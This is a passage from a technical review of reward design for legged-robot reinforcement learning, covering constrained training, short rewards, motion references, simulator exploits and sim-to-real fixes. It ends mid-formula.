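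The results also depend on the optimiser's settings. When Kim and colleagues reduced the barrier parameter t from 100 to 10, the policy stayed far from its limits and tracked commands less well. When they raised t to 1,000, unwanted body motion settled at 0.45, above its limit of 0.35. They reply that the same settings worked for all seven robots and that these tests changed t by a factor of ten. They also point out that a designer can leave an unnecessary constraint in place.

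Strict limits early in training can prevent learning, so both CaT and the barrier method of Kim and colleagues start leniently. CaT raises its termination probability on a schedule, much like a penalty schedule, and the designer has to choose the start and end values. Chane-Sane and colleagues simplify this by using one schedule for all soft constraints. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) uses a different optimisation method, which allows the constraints in training to differ from those on the robot.

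In CaT, an unusually large violation also lowers δ for all smaller ones. *SoloParkour* reduces this effect by taking the square root of each violation. A violation at 20 per cent of the largest then counts as 45 per cent, and with a maximum probability of 0.25, δ rises from 0.05 to 0.11.

### Energy limits on a humanoid

Huang and colleagues applied constrained training to BRUCE, a 70-centimetre, 4.8-kilogram humanoid. They constrained only energy and left-right symmetry, and kept twelve weighted reward terms. They report that the policy used 2.3 times less energy on the real robot than one trained by PPO with an energy penalty, and about six times less than a conventional model-based controller.

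The comparison tested nine fixed weights for the PPO penalty. In simulation, low weights didn't save enough energy, and high weights made the robot fall. The multiplier may have had an advantage because it started at 0 and could rise as the robot learned. A penalty that increases during training would share this advantage, so the comparison doesn't show how much the energy limit itself contributed.

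Huang and colleagues also had to search for the energy limit. They lowered it step by step, which took about four hours for each search, and ended with 60 joules per 24 seconds at 0.1 metres per second and 80 joules at 0.2. The units are not entirely clear, because the paper states the limit as a total for 24 seconds but defines the energy cost as a discounted sum with a factor of 0.90, which at 100 steps a second depends mostly on the next tenth of a second.

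Researchers disagree about which algorithm is best. Kim and colleagues consider Lagrangian methods unstable and sensitive to the starting values of the multipliers. Huang and colleagues tested four methods with ten seeds and found their Lagrangian method the most stable. The barrier method, depending on its weight, either exceeded the energy limit or made the robot fall sooner. But their barrier formula omits the temporary limits that Kim and colleagues added, so the two results don't contradict each other.

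Huang and colleagues also found that training became less stable as they added constraints, perhaps because a humanoid has fewer ways to satisfy them all than a quadruped. The instability may depend on the method, since the simulated Atlas satisfied all eleven of Kim and colleagues' constraints. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) used CaT to train Bolt, a biped with point-like feet, and transferred the policy to the real robot.

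### Training without a reward

*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) sets the reward to zero in the Lagrangian, leaving a sum of constraint terms weighted by the multipliers. This sum looks like an ordinary multi-term reward, except that training adjusts the weights. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong's ROGER also keeps its constraints as weighted penalties, but it retains a task reward.

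They tested the idea on Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs and wheels, which had to stand up from random poses. Twelve constraints apply at the final step and require each hip angle to be within 0.001 radians of its target and each leg's extension to be within a millimetre. Other constraints forbid falling, touching the floor with the body and swinging a hip faster than 2 radians per second, and require the body to be level at the end. The robot can reach the final pose by any route, whereas a conventional pose penalty also discourages the poses in between. Because the pose constraints give no feedback until the end, the team started training from poses close to upright and gradually moved the starting poses further away.

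The policy stood up in simulation and on the real robot. Policies trained with five hand-designed rewards didn't reach the target pose, but each reward had only a pose term and a penalty for falling. Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that no reward could work, and a carefully tuned reward with more terms would be a harder test.

Standing up suits this method because it has a clear end state. Running as fast as possible has no such state, so the designer would have to guess an achievable speed and use it as a limit. If the guess is too high, the multiplier keeps rising indefinitely, and if it is too low, the robot has no incentive to exceed it.

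## Shorter rewards and reference motions

Constraints make requirements easier to set, but the designer still has to list them. Some researchers try to shorten the list by leaving out most of the terms that describe how the robot should move. Others replace those terms with a reference motion.

### Walking with fewer than ten terms

Seo and colleagues, who trained two humanoids to walk in 15 minutes, add a reward term only if the robot needs it. Their reward, published in December 2025, has seven parts:

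- tracking of the commanded velocity and turning rate
- a target height for the swinging foot
- a penalty for joint angles far from the default pose
- penalties for feet that cross or don't point the same way
- an alive bonus
- penalties for a tilted torso
- a penalty on the action rate

Some parts contain two terms, so the total is about nine, compared with the twenty or more that they consider usual for humanoids. The reward omits the standard walking table's terms for torque, joint acceleration, foot slip and air time. The terms for pose, feet and torso still prescribe much of how the robot moves.

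Other parts of the training set-up replace some of the missing reward terms. An episode ends when anything except a foot touches the ground, so the reward needs no collision penalty. The policy can't set a joint target beyond the joint's limit. Mirrored copies of the robot's experience encourage a symmetrical gait. One command in five is to stand still, which teaches the robot not to walk on the spot. All the penalties start small and grow as episodes get longer.

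Training was fast largely because of the algorithms, FastSAC and FastTD3, since PPO was much slower with nearly the same reward. PPO also struggled when the simulator pushed the robot every one to three seconds. To prepare the policies for hardware, the team also varied mass, friction, motor gains and control delay, and mixed flat with rough ground.

Seo and colleagues write that natural behaviour can emerge from such a short reward, but they don't measure naturalness. Their walking graphs show only the reward for tracking linear velocity, so the evidence for a natural gait is their own judgement and the videos. They also didn't train the same robots with a long reward, so their result shows that about nine terms can be enough for two humanoids to walk, but not whether more terms would have made a difference. Their reward has no torque penalty, which was essential in the parkour tests of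 Gagné-Labelle and colleagues.

### Tracking a recording frame by frame

A reference motion gives the position and velocity of each body part at every moment. If the reference foot rises 8 centimetres, tracking it sets the foot clearance. If the reference foot stays still during stance, tracking its velocity discourages slipping.

*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses four equally weighted tracking terms, for the position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity of selected body parts. Each term applies the usual tracking kernel, written with σ², to the squared error averaged over those parts. Only three regularisation penalties remain, for joint-limit violations, abrupt changes in output and self-collisions.

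The reference also has to allow for drift. If a push moves the robot 30 centimetres sideways, every body part is 30 centimetres from its recorded position, even if the posture is perfect. Liao and colleagues therefore shift the reference to the robot's current horizontal position and heading before computing the errors, but keep the recorded height. An optional term rewards the robot for returning to the recorded path.

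Averaging over body parts can hide a large error in one limb. As an illustration, suppose the reward tracks ten parts with σ = 0.3 metres, and one foot is 25 centimetres too low while the other nine parts are in place. The position term then falls by only 0.07. A termination rule catches such an error by ending the episode when a hand or foot is too far from its recorded height. *VICAR* (2026), which uses a similar reward, sets that limit at 25 centimetres.

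Liao and colleagues trained policies for 25 recordings, most about three minutes long, and all the policies completed their motions in a second simulator. A real Unitree G1 humanoid then performed selected clips, including cartwheels and jumps with a full turn. Every motion used the same reward and training settings.

Starting points mattered too. The team divided each recording into one-second sections and started more episodes in sections where the policy often failed. With this method, policies learned three long recordings in 8,000 to 10,000 training iterations. When starting points were spread evenly across the recording, the policies still failed at the difficult parts after 30,000 iterations. The team didn't compare the short reward with a longer one.

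### Learning a style from a few seconds of data

Frame-by-frame tracking ties a robot to the timing of a recording, which is a problem if an operator wants to choose the robot's speed and direction. An adversarial motion prior avoids this by rewarding movement that resembles the recordings in general. As in GAIL, the reward comes from a discriminator, which here compares the policy's movement with the recordings.

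Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, applied this method to the A1 quadruped. They used 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd that paced, trotted, cantered and turned. The discriminator receives two successive states and learns to output D = 1 for the dog's motion, adapted to the robot's body, and D = −1 for the policy's. The style reward is

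max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

The style reward is 1 when D is 1 and 0 when D is −1. If the discriminator can't distinguish the two motions, its best output is 0, which gives a style reward of 0.75. The total reward is 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times a reward for tracking the commanded velocity.

The team compared this with the velocity reward alone and with a version of Rudin and colleagues' reward that has 13 style terms. The table shows the mechanical cost of transport in simulation, which counts only positive power.

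| Command | Motion prior | 13 style terms | No style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

The policy trained with the motion prior used 21 to 32 per cent less energy than the one trained with hand-written style terms. Both had an average speed error of 0.06 metres per second, though the robot ran slightly slow with the motion prior and slightly fast with the hand-written terms. The policy trained with no style reward tracked speed best overall, but it moved the robot by vibrating its legs, which the team considered too violent for hardware.

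Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to move efficiently from the dog's recorded motion. On the real A1, the policy switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second. The comparison doesn't show that a recording saves more energy than a direct energy penalty would, because the hand-written reward penalises torque but not power. Fu and colleagues got efficient gaits on the same robot with an energy penalty and no recording.

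A discriminator can also reduce the work of choosing reward weights. *T-GMP* (2026) reports that its style reward made humanoid training much less sensitive to these weights, so one set needed little adjustment between runs. The full reward still includes terms for smoothness and energy.

However, *PRIOR* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) lists problems with the discriminator, including mode collapse, in which the policy copies only a few of the recorded movements, and sensitivity to training settings. Han and colleagues expect these problems to be worse on difficult terrain, where the robot has to depart from the recording. In place of a discriminator, they blend recorded gait cycles to suit the commanded speed and reward the policy for following the blended motion.

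Their simulated humanoid crossed all the test terrain both with and without this reference. The average reward was higher with the reference (26.3 versus 23.7), which they interpret as a sign of better movement. The higher figure presumably includes the reward for following the reference, so the two aren't comparable. They also kept six hand-written reward terms for the feet, such as penalties for stumbling and for stepping on edges, because a recording of flat walking doesn't show where to step on stairs.

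### Did long rewards make up for bad data?

A recording of human motion has to be converted to the robot's proportions before the robot can track it. This step, called retargeting, can make feet slide or sink into the floor and hands pass through the box they should be holding. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *OmniRetarget* that many earlier rewards were long because designers added terms for contact, slip and air time to keep the robot from copying these errors.

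Their own reward has five terms: body tracking, object tracking, action rate, joint limits and self-collision. The count is low partly because body tracking combines four quantities that *BeyondMimic* lists separately. They took the weights from *BeyondMimic* without tuning them.

Most of the effort went into making the reference motion. The software connects points on the person, the object and the ground into a mesh, then searches for the robot pose that distorts the mesh least. The pose must avoid collisions, stay within the limits on joint angles and speeds, and keep a planted foot in place. Yang and colleagues trained policies on references from four retargeting methods, all with the same short reward. The table shows how often the simulated robot completed the motion.

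| Retargeting method | Carrying objects | Climbing and crawling |
|---|---|---|
| OmniRetarget | 82% | 95% |
| PHC | 71% | 53% |
| GMR | 51% | 79% |
| VideoMimic | 4% | 52% |

On flat ground without objects, policies trained on OmniRetarget's references and those trained on an existing Unitree dataset all succeeded every time, although the Unitree references had more foot sliding and penetration.

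These results support half of the argument, that a short reward works better with cleaner references. To test the other half, the team would also have had to train on the poor references with a long reward and see whether the success rate recovered. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) likewise finds that sinking feet, self-intersection and sudden jumps in velocity harm some motions when the reward is short. But it also introduces GMR and reports that it gave higher success rates than the other retargeting methods tested, whereas GMR did poorly with objects in the table above.

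Retargeting can also need tuning. *ReActor* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that OmniRetarget failed to work across a full dataset with its standard settings, though adjusting them for each motion might help. The designer would then be tuning retargeting settings instead of reward weights.

### Does a reference make walking more natural?

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RuN*, measured how closely a simulated G1's walking and running resembled human motion. Their method first trains a network on 400 human motion sequences to generate joint angles for a commanded speed. The policy then adds corrections to these angles to keep the robot balanced:

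joint target = reference angle + correction

The comparison includes Humanoid-Gym, which uses no recordings; an adversarial motion prior; and a generative motion prior (GMP), in which the policy tracks a generated reference without this addition. Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much the statistics of the robot's motion differ from those of a human dataset. Lower values are better in both columns.

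| Method | FID | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-Gym | 3.87 | 0.273 |
| Adversarial motion prior | 2.82 | 0.290 |
| GMP | 1.19 | 0.317 |
| RuN | 0.88 | 0.287 |

Humanoid-Gym followed speed commands best and resembled human motion least. The methods differ little in velocity error but widely in FID. FID naturally favours methods that learn from human recordings, and a low value doesn't mean a gait is efficient or stable. The results have no error ranges, so the ranking of the closest methods is uncertain.

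The reward still mattered even though the joint targets already included the reference. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for matching the reference joint angles, FID rose to 4.06, worse than Humanoid-Gym's, because the corrections could then override the reference. When they removed the velocity reward instead, FID stayed low at 0.95, but the velocity error rose to 1.69 metres per second.

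RuN's reward is also long, with two terms for imitation, two for velocity and twelve for regularisation, including penalties on foot slip, energy and the first and second differences of the output. The recording made the gait more human-like but did not replace the usual penalties.

### References the robot can't follow

A robot may be unable to perform a motion that a person can, as Yang and colleagues found with a backflip off a wall. A human foot bends to grip the wall, but the G1's rigid foot has to meet it more squarely. The researchers removed the reward term for tracking foot orientation and allowed position errors of up to 50 centimetres, instead of 25, before ending an episode. The real robot then completed the flip in all five attempts. These changes worked because a feasible flip existed close to the recorded one.

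Bora had less success with a simulated humanoid that was supposed to lift one leg. The hand-designed reference motion respected every joint limit, but in the lifted pose the robot's centre of mass was 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot holding that pose would fall over. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration. Each change improved the quantity it targeted, but the trained policy never stood on one leg.

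If the robot can't follow the reference motion without falling, a large fall penalty means the highest-scoring policy will use a different motion that still tracks the reference well, such as one that keeps both feet on the floor and matches most of the joint angles. Adding reward terms can change which achievable motion scores best, but the robot still won't be able to follow the reference without falling.

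Bora repaired the reference by leaning the robot over its supporting leg and turning the ankle the opposite way to keep the foot flat. Each degree of lean moved the centre of mass by about 0.95 centimetres, so moving it 21 centimetres would take about 22 degrees. Bora used 20, which left an offset of 2 centimetres.

Repairing the reference motion wasn't enough, because a policy that had to learn the lean from the reward moved the joint that produces it only 1 to 3 degrees. Bora therefore added the reference angles directly to the joint targets, as in RuN. With the policy's corrections set to zero, the robot then kept its foot off the ground for the whole motion. Since the reward also failed with a feasible reference, the seven earlier failures may have come partly from poor exploration. This was tested on only one simulated robot with one training seed.

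Before training, a designer can check whether the reference motion keeps the robot's centre of mass over its supporting foot, but this check applies only to slow movements. A running or jumping robot can have its centre of mass well outside its supporting foot without falling, because it lands on the other foot in time. For these motions, the designer has to test the reference in a physics simulation.

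## Simulator exploits and reward terms that fail on real robots

A motion that works in a physics simulator can still fail on hardware. The training code computes every reward term from simulated quantities, so the return that it maximises has two parts:

simulated return = real return + simulator error

Suppose one gait would have a return of 80 on the real robot and another would have 50, but simulator error adds 2 to the first and 40 to the second. The optimiser picks the second gait because its simulated return is 90, against 82 for the first. Training compares a huge number of movements and keeps those with large positive errors, so this can happen even if the errors don't favour the policy on average.

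### Free energy

A simulator advances in small time steps. The simplest method, explicit Euler integration, assumes that speeds and forces keep their starting values throughout each step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, this multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (2πfh)²

where f is the frequency of the bounce and h is the time step. With a step of 1 millisecond, a bounce at 1 Hz gains about 4 per cent more energy each second, while a twitch at 10 Hz gains about fiftyfold. Fast movements therefore collect far more free energy than slow ones.

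Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe simulator exploits that Karl Sims encountered in the 1990s. Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks by copying and varying the highest-scoring ones. Because his simulator used Euler integration, some swimmers could reach unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. Some jumpers launched themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a collision bug. After Sims fixed the bugs, the creatures evolved physically realistic ways of moving.

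Better integration removes much of this energy. Bullet, the physics engine that Tan and colleagues used for Minitaur, calculates the new speed first and then uses it to update the position. This keeps the bouncing weight's energy from growing steadily if the time step is short compared with the bounce.

Contact with the ground can also create energy. A foot that moves down at 1 metre per second travels 5 millimetres in a 5-millisecond step, so it may already be 5 millimetres inside the ground when the simulator detects the contact. If the simulator then pushes it out like a spring of stiffness k, it adds energy of

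½k(vh)²

where v is the foot's speed. With an illustrative stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, this is 0.25 joules, enough to lift a 1-kilogram robot by 2.5 centimetres. Doubling the time step quadruples the energy.

Lehman and colleagues report that Cheney and colleagues' simulated soft robots exploited a simulator error. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved bodies of only a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps. The force that pushed them back out made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers added damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose the time step.

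A policy can exploit a simulator's friction model to reposition a robot's feet without lifting them. Real dry friction holds a loaded foot still until the sideways force exceeds a limit. That sudden switch is hard to compute, so some simulators make friction proportional to sliding speed when the foot moves slowly. A loaded foot then creeps under any sideways force. If friction rises by 2,000 newtons for each metre per second, a sideways force of 20 newtons moves the simulated foot at 1 centimetre per second, while the real foot would stay where it is.

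Sometimes agents exploit a mistake in the designer's set-up even though the physics engine works as intended. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek by Baker and colleagues, in which the seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them over the hiders' walls. The players could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so they could move a box while standing on it. The hiders, by contrast, exploited a flaw in the contact physics by pushing ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall.

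### Which reward paid for it?

Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward, which the designer should revise, from a flawed environment, which needs a bug fixed or a missing rule added. One test is whether the behaviour would still earn the reward under correct physics. Sims first scored his land creatures by average speed over ten seconds, and they evolved into tall towers that fell over. A real tower would also gain speed by falling, so a more accurate simulator wouldn't have helped. Sims instead let each creature settle before scoring began.

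When Escontrela and colleagues trained a simulated robot with only a velocity reward, it learned to vibrate its legs. The motion was too violent to try on hardware, so it is unclear how much of the speed came from simulator error.

*Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization* (Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti, 2021) provides a clearer case of feet hitting the ground too hard. The researchers trained Solo8, a small quadruped, to hop and bound in two stages. The first stage rewarded the policy for following a planned motion, with no penalty for hard landings. Policies from this stage followed the motion well in simulation, but on the robot they stood still, shook or hit the ground hard. The researchers explain that hard impacts exploit weaknesses in the simulated contact model.

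Some policies also got the same tracking reward by reproducing the rocking of a bound with all four feet on the ground. More accurate simulated physics wouldn't fix this fault. For the second stage, the researchers added a reward for having only the front feet, only the back feet or no feet on the ground.

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, report two faults from earlier attempts to train a Go1 quadruped. The policy drove joints to their limits for single time steps, and the calves scraped along the ground when the robot walked backwards. They don't identify which reward term encouraged this behavior. Velocity tracking is the likely one, because the robot could still move as commanded with both faults, and simulated joint stops and calves don't wear out.

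They responded by adding penalties to the reward. Each joint at its limit now subtracts 100 per step, while perfect tracking of speed and turning adds 10, so a single step with one joint at its limit cancels ten steps of perfect tracking. Thigh contact subtracts 10 and calf contact subtracts 1. The final policy worked on the real robot, but it also used a learned motor model, and the paper has no measurements from before the penalties were added.

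### How a reward term can widen the gap

Contact force is risky to use in a reward because its simulated value depends on the contact model. Suppose a leg with an effective mass of 1 kilogram lands at 0.5 metres per second. Stopping it takes an impulse of 0.5 newton-seconds. A simulator with rigid contacts may deliver this impulse in one time step, while a rubber foot spreads it over a longer period. The table shows illustrative forces and the penalty for each, using the weight of 0.00002 that Dowdy and Chagas Vaz give to squared foot force.

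| Contact | Duration | Average force | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 2 ms time step | 2 ms | 250 N | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 5 ms time step | 5 ms | 100 N | 0.20 |
| Rubber foot | 10 ms | 50 N | 0.05 |

The landing is the same in every row, but the largest penalty is 25 times the smallest. Sampling can add another error. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz run ten physics steps for each control step. If the reward uses only the force from the last of these steps, it misses nine out of ten impacts that last one physics step.

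Lehman and colleagues describe how Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, giving better scores for lower forces. The software produced forces so large that the number overflowed and came out as zero, which earned a perfect score.

The foot-slip penalty has a similar weakness, because it applies only when the code counts a foot as in contact with the floor. If contact requires at least 1 newton of force, a foot that skims the floor with 0.5 newtons can move at any speed without a penalty. That foot may catch on small bumps in a real floor.

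A reward can also fail to account for damage that happens only on the real robot. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, trained a quadruped with an arm on its back to throw, lift weights and pull a sled. The movements broke two links of the arm and slightly bent a third. Ordinary simulated links can't break, so a reward for throwing distance doesn't include this damage. The team reinforced the arm and updated its simulated mass.

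Reward terms can also address heat and noise. *Olaf* (2025) uses both kinds to train a walking robot based on an animated character. It reports that the thermal term kept the motors from overheating during long deployments, with no noticeable loss of performance.

Finally, a term can reward precision that depends on one exact physical value. Suppose an arm has to deliver a block to a target and can either place it there or let it slide. A block released at 1 metre per second slides 10.2 centimetres if the friction coefficient is 0.5, and 12.7 centimetres if it is 0.4. With friction fixed at 0.5 in the simulator, sliding and placing both earn the full reward, but sliding is faster. If the reward is exp(−(error in cm)²), the same slide earns only about 0.0015 when the coefficient is 0.4. A wider reward would raise the score for this miss without making the slide more accurate. Varying the friction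 during training lowers the average reward for sliding, which favours placing the block.

Tan and colleagues measured how much a policy's return depended on Minitaur's simulated inertia. A policy trained without randomisation had the highest peak return, but its return could drop sharply when the inertia differed from its training value.

### What worked on hardware

Some remedies change the reward, and others change the simulator. The table lists comparisons on real robots.

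| Remedy | What it changes | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-impact term, *Olaf* | reward | baseline sound level | 13.5 dB quieter |
| Motor and delay model, Tan and colleagues | simulator | fell immediately | galloped at 1.18 m/s (1.34 in simulation) |
| Random pushes without that model, Tan and colleagues | simulator | poor trot | poor trot |
| Learned motor model, Hwangbo and colleagues | simulator | could not take a step | average speed error of 2.2% |
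| Injected joint torques, *Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* | simulator | fell on a gym mat (ordinary randomisation) | crossed the mat |

The results come from different robots and have different units, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. The foot-impact term made a working robot quieter, while the motor models enabled walking in robots that otherwise couldn't walk.

### Softer landings

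Bogdanovic and colleagues penalise contact force only above a limit. If F is the total force on the four feet, the term is

−kF if F exceeds the limit, and 0 otherwise

The penalty is therefore zero for ordinary loads but jumps at the limit. With a limit of 100 newtons, the penalty is zero at 99 newtons and 101k at 101 newtons.

They then dropped the real robot from heights of up to 1 metre. The landing force was barely higher than in its normal half-metre hops. They estimated the force from motor torques, which leaves out some of the energy the robot's structure absorbs. The policies from the first stage hit the ground hard and were fragile on the robot, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the force term, because the second stage also varied ground height and friction, started the robot in more positions, replaced the tracking reward and penalised sudden changes in torque.

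Another of their terms penalises the distance between a joint's target and the angle the joint reaches one step later. If a joint stays far from its target, its motion depends heavily on the exact strength of the motor and its controller. These details matter less when the joint can follow its target. The policy can still set an unreachable target to push against the ground, but it incurs a penalty. The team considers this term crucial for transferring policies without randomising the robot's own parameters.

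Penalizing landing speed is a common alternative to penalizing force. The speed just before contact doesn't depend on how the simulator resolves the contact, so it is usually easier to simulate. *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* (2025) trained a policy for Sony's robot dog aibo with penalties on foot speed at contact, joint acceleration and the body's angular acceleration. All three were lower than the baseline policy's in simulation, and the real robot's footsteps were quieter. This supports the penalties as a group but doesn't show which of them reduced the noise.

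The comparison in *Olaf* is cleaner because the researchers added a single foot-impact term. In a five-minute run, the term reduced noise by 13.5 decibels, which is a reduction in sound power by a factor of about 22. The robot still followed its reference motion closely, but the term smoothed out small details, such as a dip of the foot in mid-swing.

*QuietWalk* (2026) argues for penalising estimated impact force, because foot speed is only a proxy for it. The objection is fair, since a stiff leg hits harder than a yielding one at the same speed. But a force penalty depends on an accurate estimate. *QuietWalk* also notes that the aibo and Olaf projects reported a trade-off between quietness and robustness. A foot that always lands gently may be too slow to catch the robot after a push.

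### Correcting the motors

Tan and colleagues first took a Minitaur apart and measured its parts, but the simulator's largest errors were in the motors and the delays. Bullet's default motor control solves for the joint's state at the end of each time step, so it stays stable at settings that make a real motor oscillate. Their first replacement assumed that torque always rises in proportion to current. Real torque levels off at high currents, and the robot often sank or couldn't lift its feet. They added this levelling off, along with measured delays of 3 milliseconds in the motor controller and 15 to 19 milliseconds in the walking policy.

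They tested the corrections on trotting, using the same reward throughout. For each version of the simulator, they trained 100 policies and ran the best three on the robot three times each. Policies trained in the original simulator did poorly on the robot, with or without random pushes during training. Policies trained in the corrected simulator with random pushes earned similar returns in simulation and on the robot. Removing either the motor model or the delays from the simulator made the policies fail on the robot.

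The policy's inputs also affect how well it transfers to the robot. Adding motor angles to inputs of body tilt and rotation raised the return in simulation but lowered it on the robot. The team suggests that with more inputs, real readings are less likely to resemble the training data.

A designer can also learn the motor model from data. Hwangbo and colleagues trained a torque network for ANYmal that includes the effects of delays, friction and the motor's control software. The network took about half the computing time, but the simulation still ran roughly a thousand times faster than real time.

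That method needs torque measurements, which many robots can't provide. Fey and colleagues therefore trained a network to add a corrective torque at each simulated joint of the arm, based on the last 100 milliseconds of errors in position and speed. They rewarded the network for making the simulated joint move like the real one during 20-second replays of recorded commands. The recordings included about 50 seconds of regular waves for each motor and five minutes of random commands. With the arm fixed in place, the correction brought simulated and real throwing distances closer together than standard methods did, and the real throws went further.

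*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) proposes the opposite approach, using a low-level controller to make each real motor behave like the simple model used in training. The reward and simulator can stay the same, but the method works only within the motor's speed and torque limits.

The contact model can also determine whether a gait transfers. *DiffSim2Real* (2024) trained a quadruped in a differentiable simulator, which calculates how small changes in action affect the motion. Common soft and hard contact models didn't produce transferable gaits, but policies trained with a smoothed contact model worked on a real robot. Training needed less than a tenth of the data that PPO uses. However, the results were sensitive to the reward and physical settings, and the gaits were not as good as the best from ordinary reinforcement learning.

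More accurate predictions don't always make a simulator better for training. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines simulators in which a network predicts the next state of ANYmal. Policies trained in these simulators were then tested on walking in a separate, hand-built physics model. Simulators with lower prediction error over one or eight steps sometimes produced policies that walked worse. Every simulator trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still. A likely reason is that optimisation pushes the policy towards states where the prediction is wrong, even if those states are rare in the test data.

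Dharna and colleagues describe a similar exploit in a learned copy of the video game Doom. The controller found movements that kept the simulated monsters from firing, a weakness the game's developers had never programmed.

### Randomisation and injected torques

Some simulator errors are too hard to measure, so designers randomise the simulator's settings instead. *Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* argues that ordinary randomisation covers only errors that the simulator's equations can express. Changing a mass or friction setting has the same effect on the motion as adding some torque at the joints, but the available settings can produce only certain patterns of torque. If the simulator has no setting for springy joints, randomising the other settings will not prepare the policy for them.

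The method adds joint torques of up to 50 newton-metres and body forces of up to 80 newtons directly to the simulated robot. A small neural network computes these disturbances from the robot's state. The network is never trained, and the software gives it random weights at the start of each episode. Half of the simulated robots get no disturbance, so the policy can also learn a normal gait.

The team tested the method on TOCABI, a 100-kilogram humanoid. The table shows average speeds in a second simulator at a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second. "Random forces" is an earlier method whose disturbances don't depend on the robot's state.

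| Test | Ordinary randomisation | Random forces | Injected torques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal settings | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| High joint damping and friction | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Springy joints, absent from training | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

Only the new method kept walking at a useful speed with springy joints, though it slowed by more than half. The 0.42 figure is puzzling because the paper also reports a typical forward error of only 0.20 metres per second for ordinary randomisation under normal settings. The two tests may have used different command sequences.

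On the real robot, policies trained with ordinary randomisation, random forces and injected torques tracked commands about equally well on the laboratory floor, and ordinary randomisation was the best at turning. On a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick, all the policies trained with ordinary randomisation fell, some of those trained with random forces got across, and all of those trained with injected torques did. Injecting torques therefore helps with large, unmodelled errors, but it may add little where the simulator is already good enough.

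### Using real data

Researchers can use measurements from real robots to correct the simulator, the reward or the policy itself. Fey and colleagues corrected the simulator, then fine-tuned the policy in it with a reward for the athletic task. Nai and colleagues used battery measurements to correct the reward's energy term, then fine-tuned the policy in simulation.

Training on the physical robot, as Bohlinger and colleagues did with their quadruped, removes simulator error but doesn't repair a flawed reward. Tan and colleagues also point out that resetting a walking robot and collecting data continuously are difficult, so they improved the simulator instead.

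### When a penalty hides a modelling fault

Adding a penalty can make a policy work on hardware without correcting the error that made it fail. Suppose a simulated motor provides up to 40 newton-metres at any speed, while the real motor's limit falls as the joint speeds up:

limit = 40 × (1 − joint speed/20)

At 10 radians per second, the motor's real torque limit is 20 newton-metres. If the policy relies on 35 newton-metres at that speed, the real leg moves too slowly and the robot may fall. The designer could raise the torque penalty until the policy stays below 20. The robot would then stop falling, but it would also give up torques that the motor can deliver at lower speeds. At 2 radians per second the limit is 36 newton-metres, so the robot could have used 35 to push off from a crouch.

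Putting the limit into the simulator rules out only torques the real robot cannot produce. Fey and colleagues did this with a formula of the same form, and also capped the arm's total power because the real arm otherwise switched into a protective mode.

A penalty may also stop working when the task changes. At a higher commanded speed, the policy can gain more tracking reward from the impossible torque than the penalty subtracts, and the robot starts falling again. If the designer raises the penalty again, the robot may become even slower.

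Randomisation can also lead to timid motion, so Tan and colleagues kept its ranges close to measured values. A simulator error can cause timid motion directly. With the default motor model, which seemed to damp the joints too strongly, their reward produced a slow walk. The same reward produced a gallop after they corrected the model.

A designer can look for a modelling fault by replaying the real robot's recorded commands in the simulator and comparing the simulated joint angles with the measured ones. If they soon diverge, a new penalty will at best steer the policy away from the fault. Close agreement is less conclusive, because the policy may later reach states that the recording doesn't contain.

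Testing a policy in a simulator with known errors can show which errors the policy tolerates. *Contact-UAN* (2026) defines three such tests for a humanoid, with control delays of one to three steps and increasing errors in joint friction, damping and angle readings. To measure the benefit of a new motor model on hardware, the designer should keep the reward and training settings fixed, as *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) does for the small robot miniPi. If the reward also changes, the designer can't tell whether the robot improved because the model is more accurate or because the policy now avoids the movements the model gets wrong.

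## Policies that scored well and moved badly

A policy can score well and move badly even when the simulated physics is accurate. The reward may have no term for what went wrong, or the designer's test may not be able to detect it.

### Odd gaits in standard benchmarks

HalfCheetah, a popular test task, is a two-legged runner that can move only forwards or backwards in a vertical plane. *GEP-PG* (2018) gives its reward at each step as

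v − 0.1 × (sum of squared actions)

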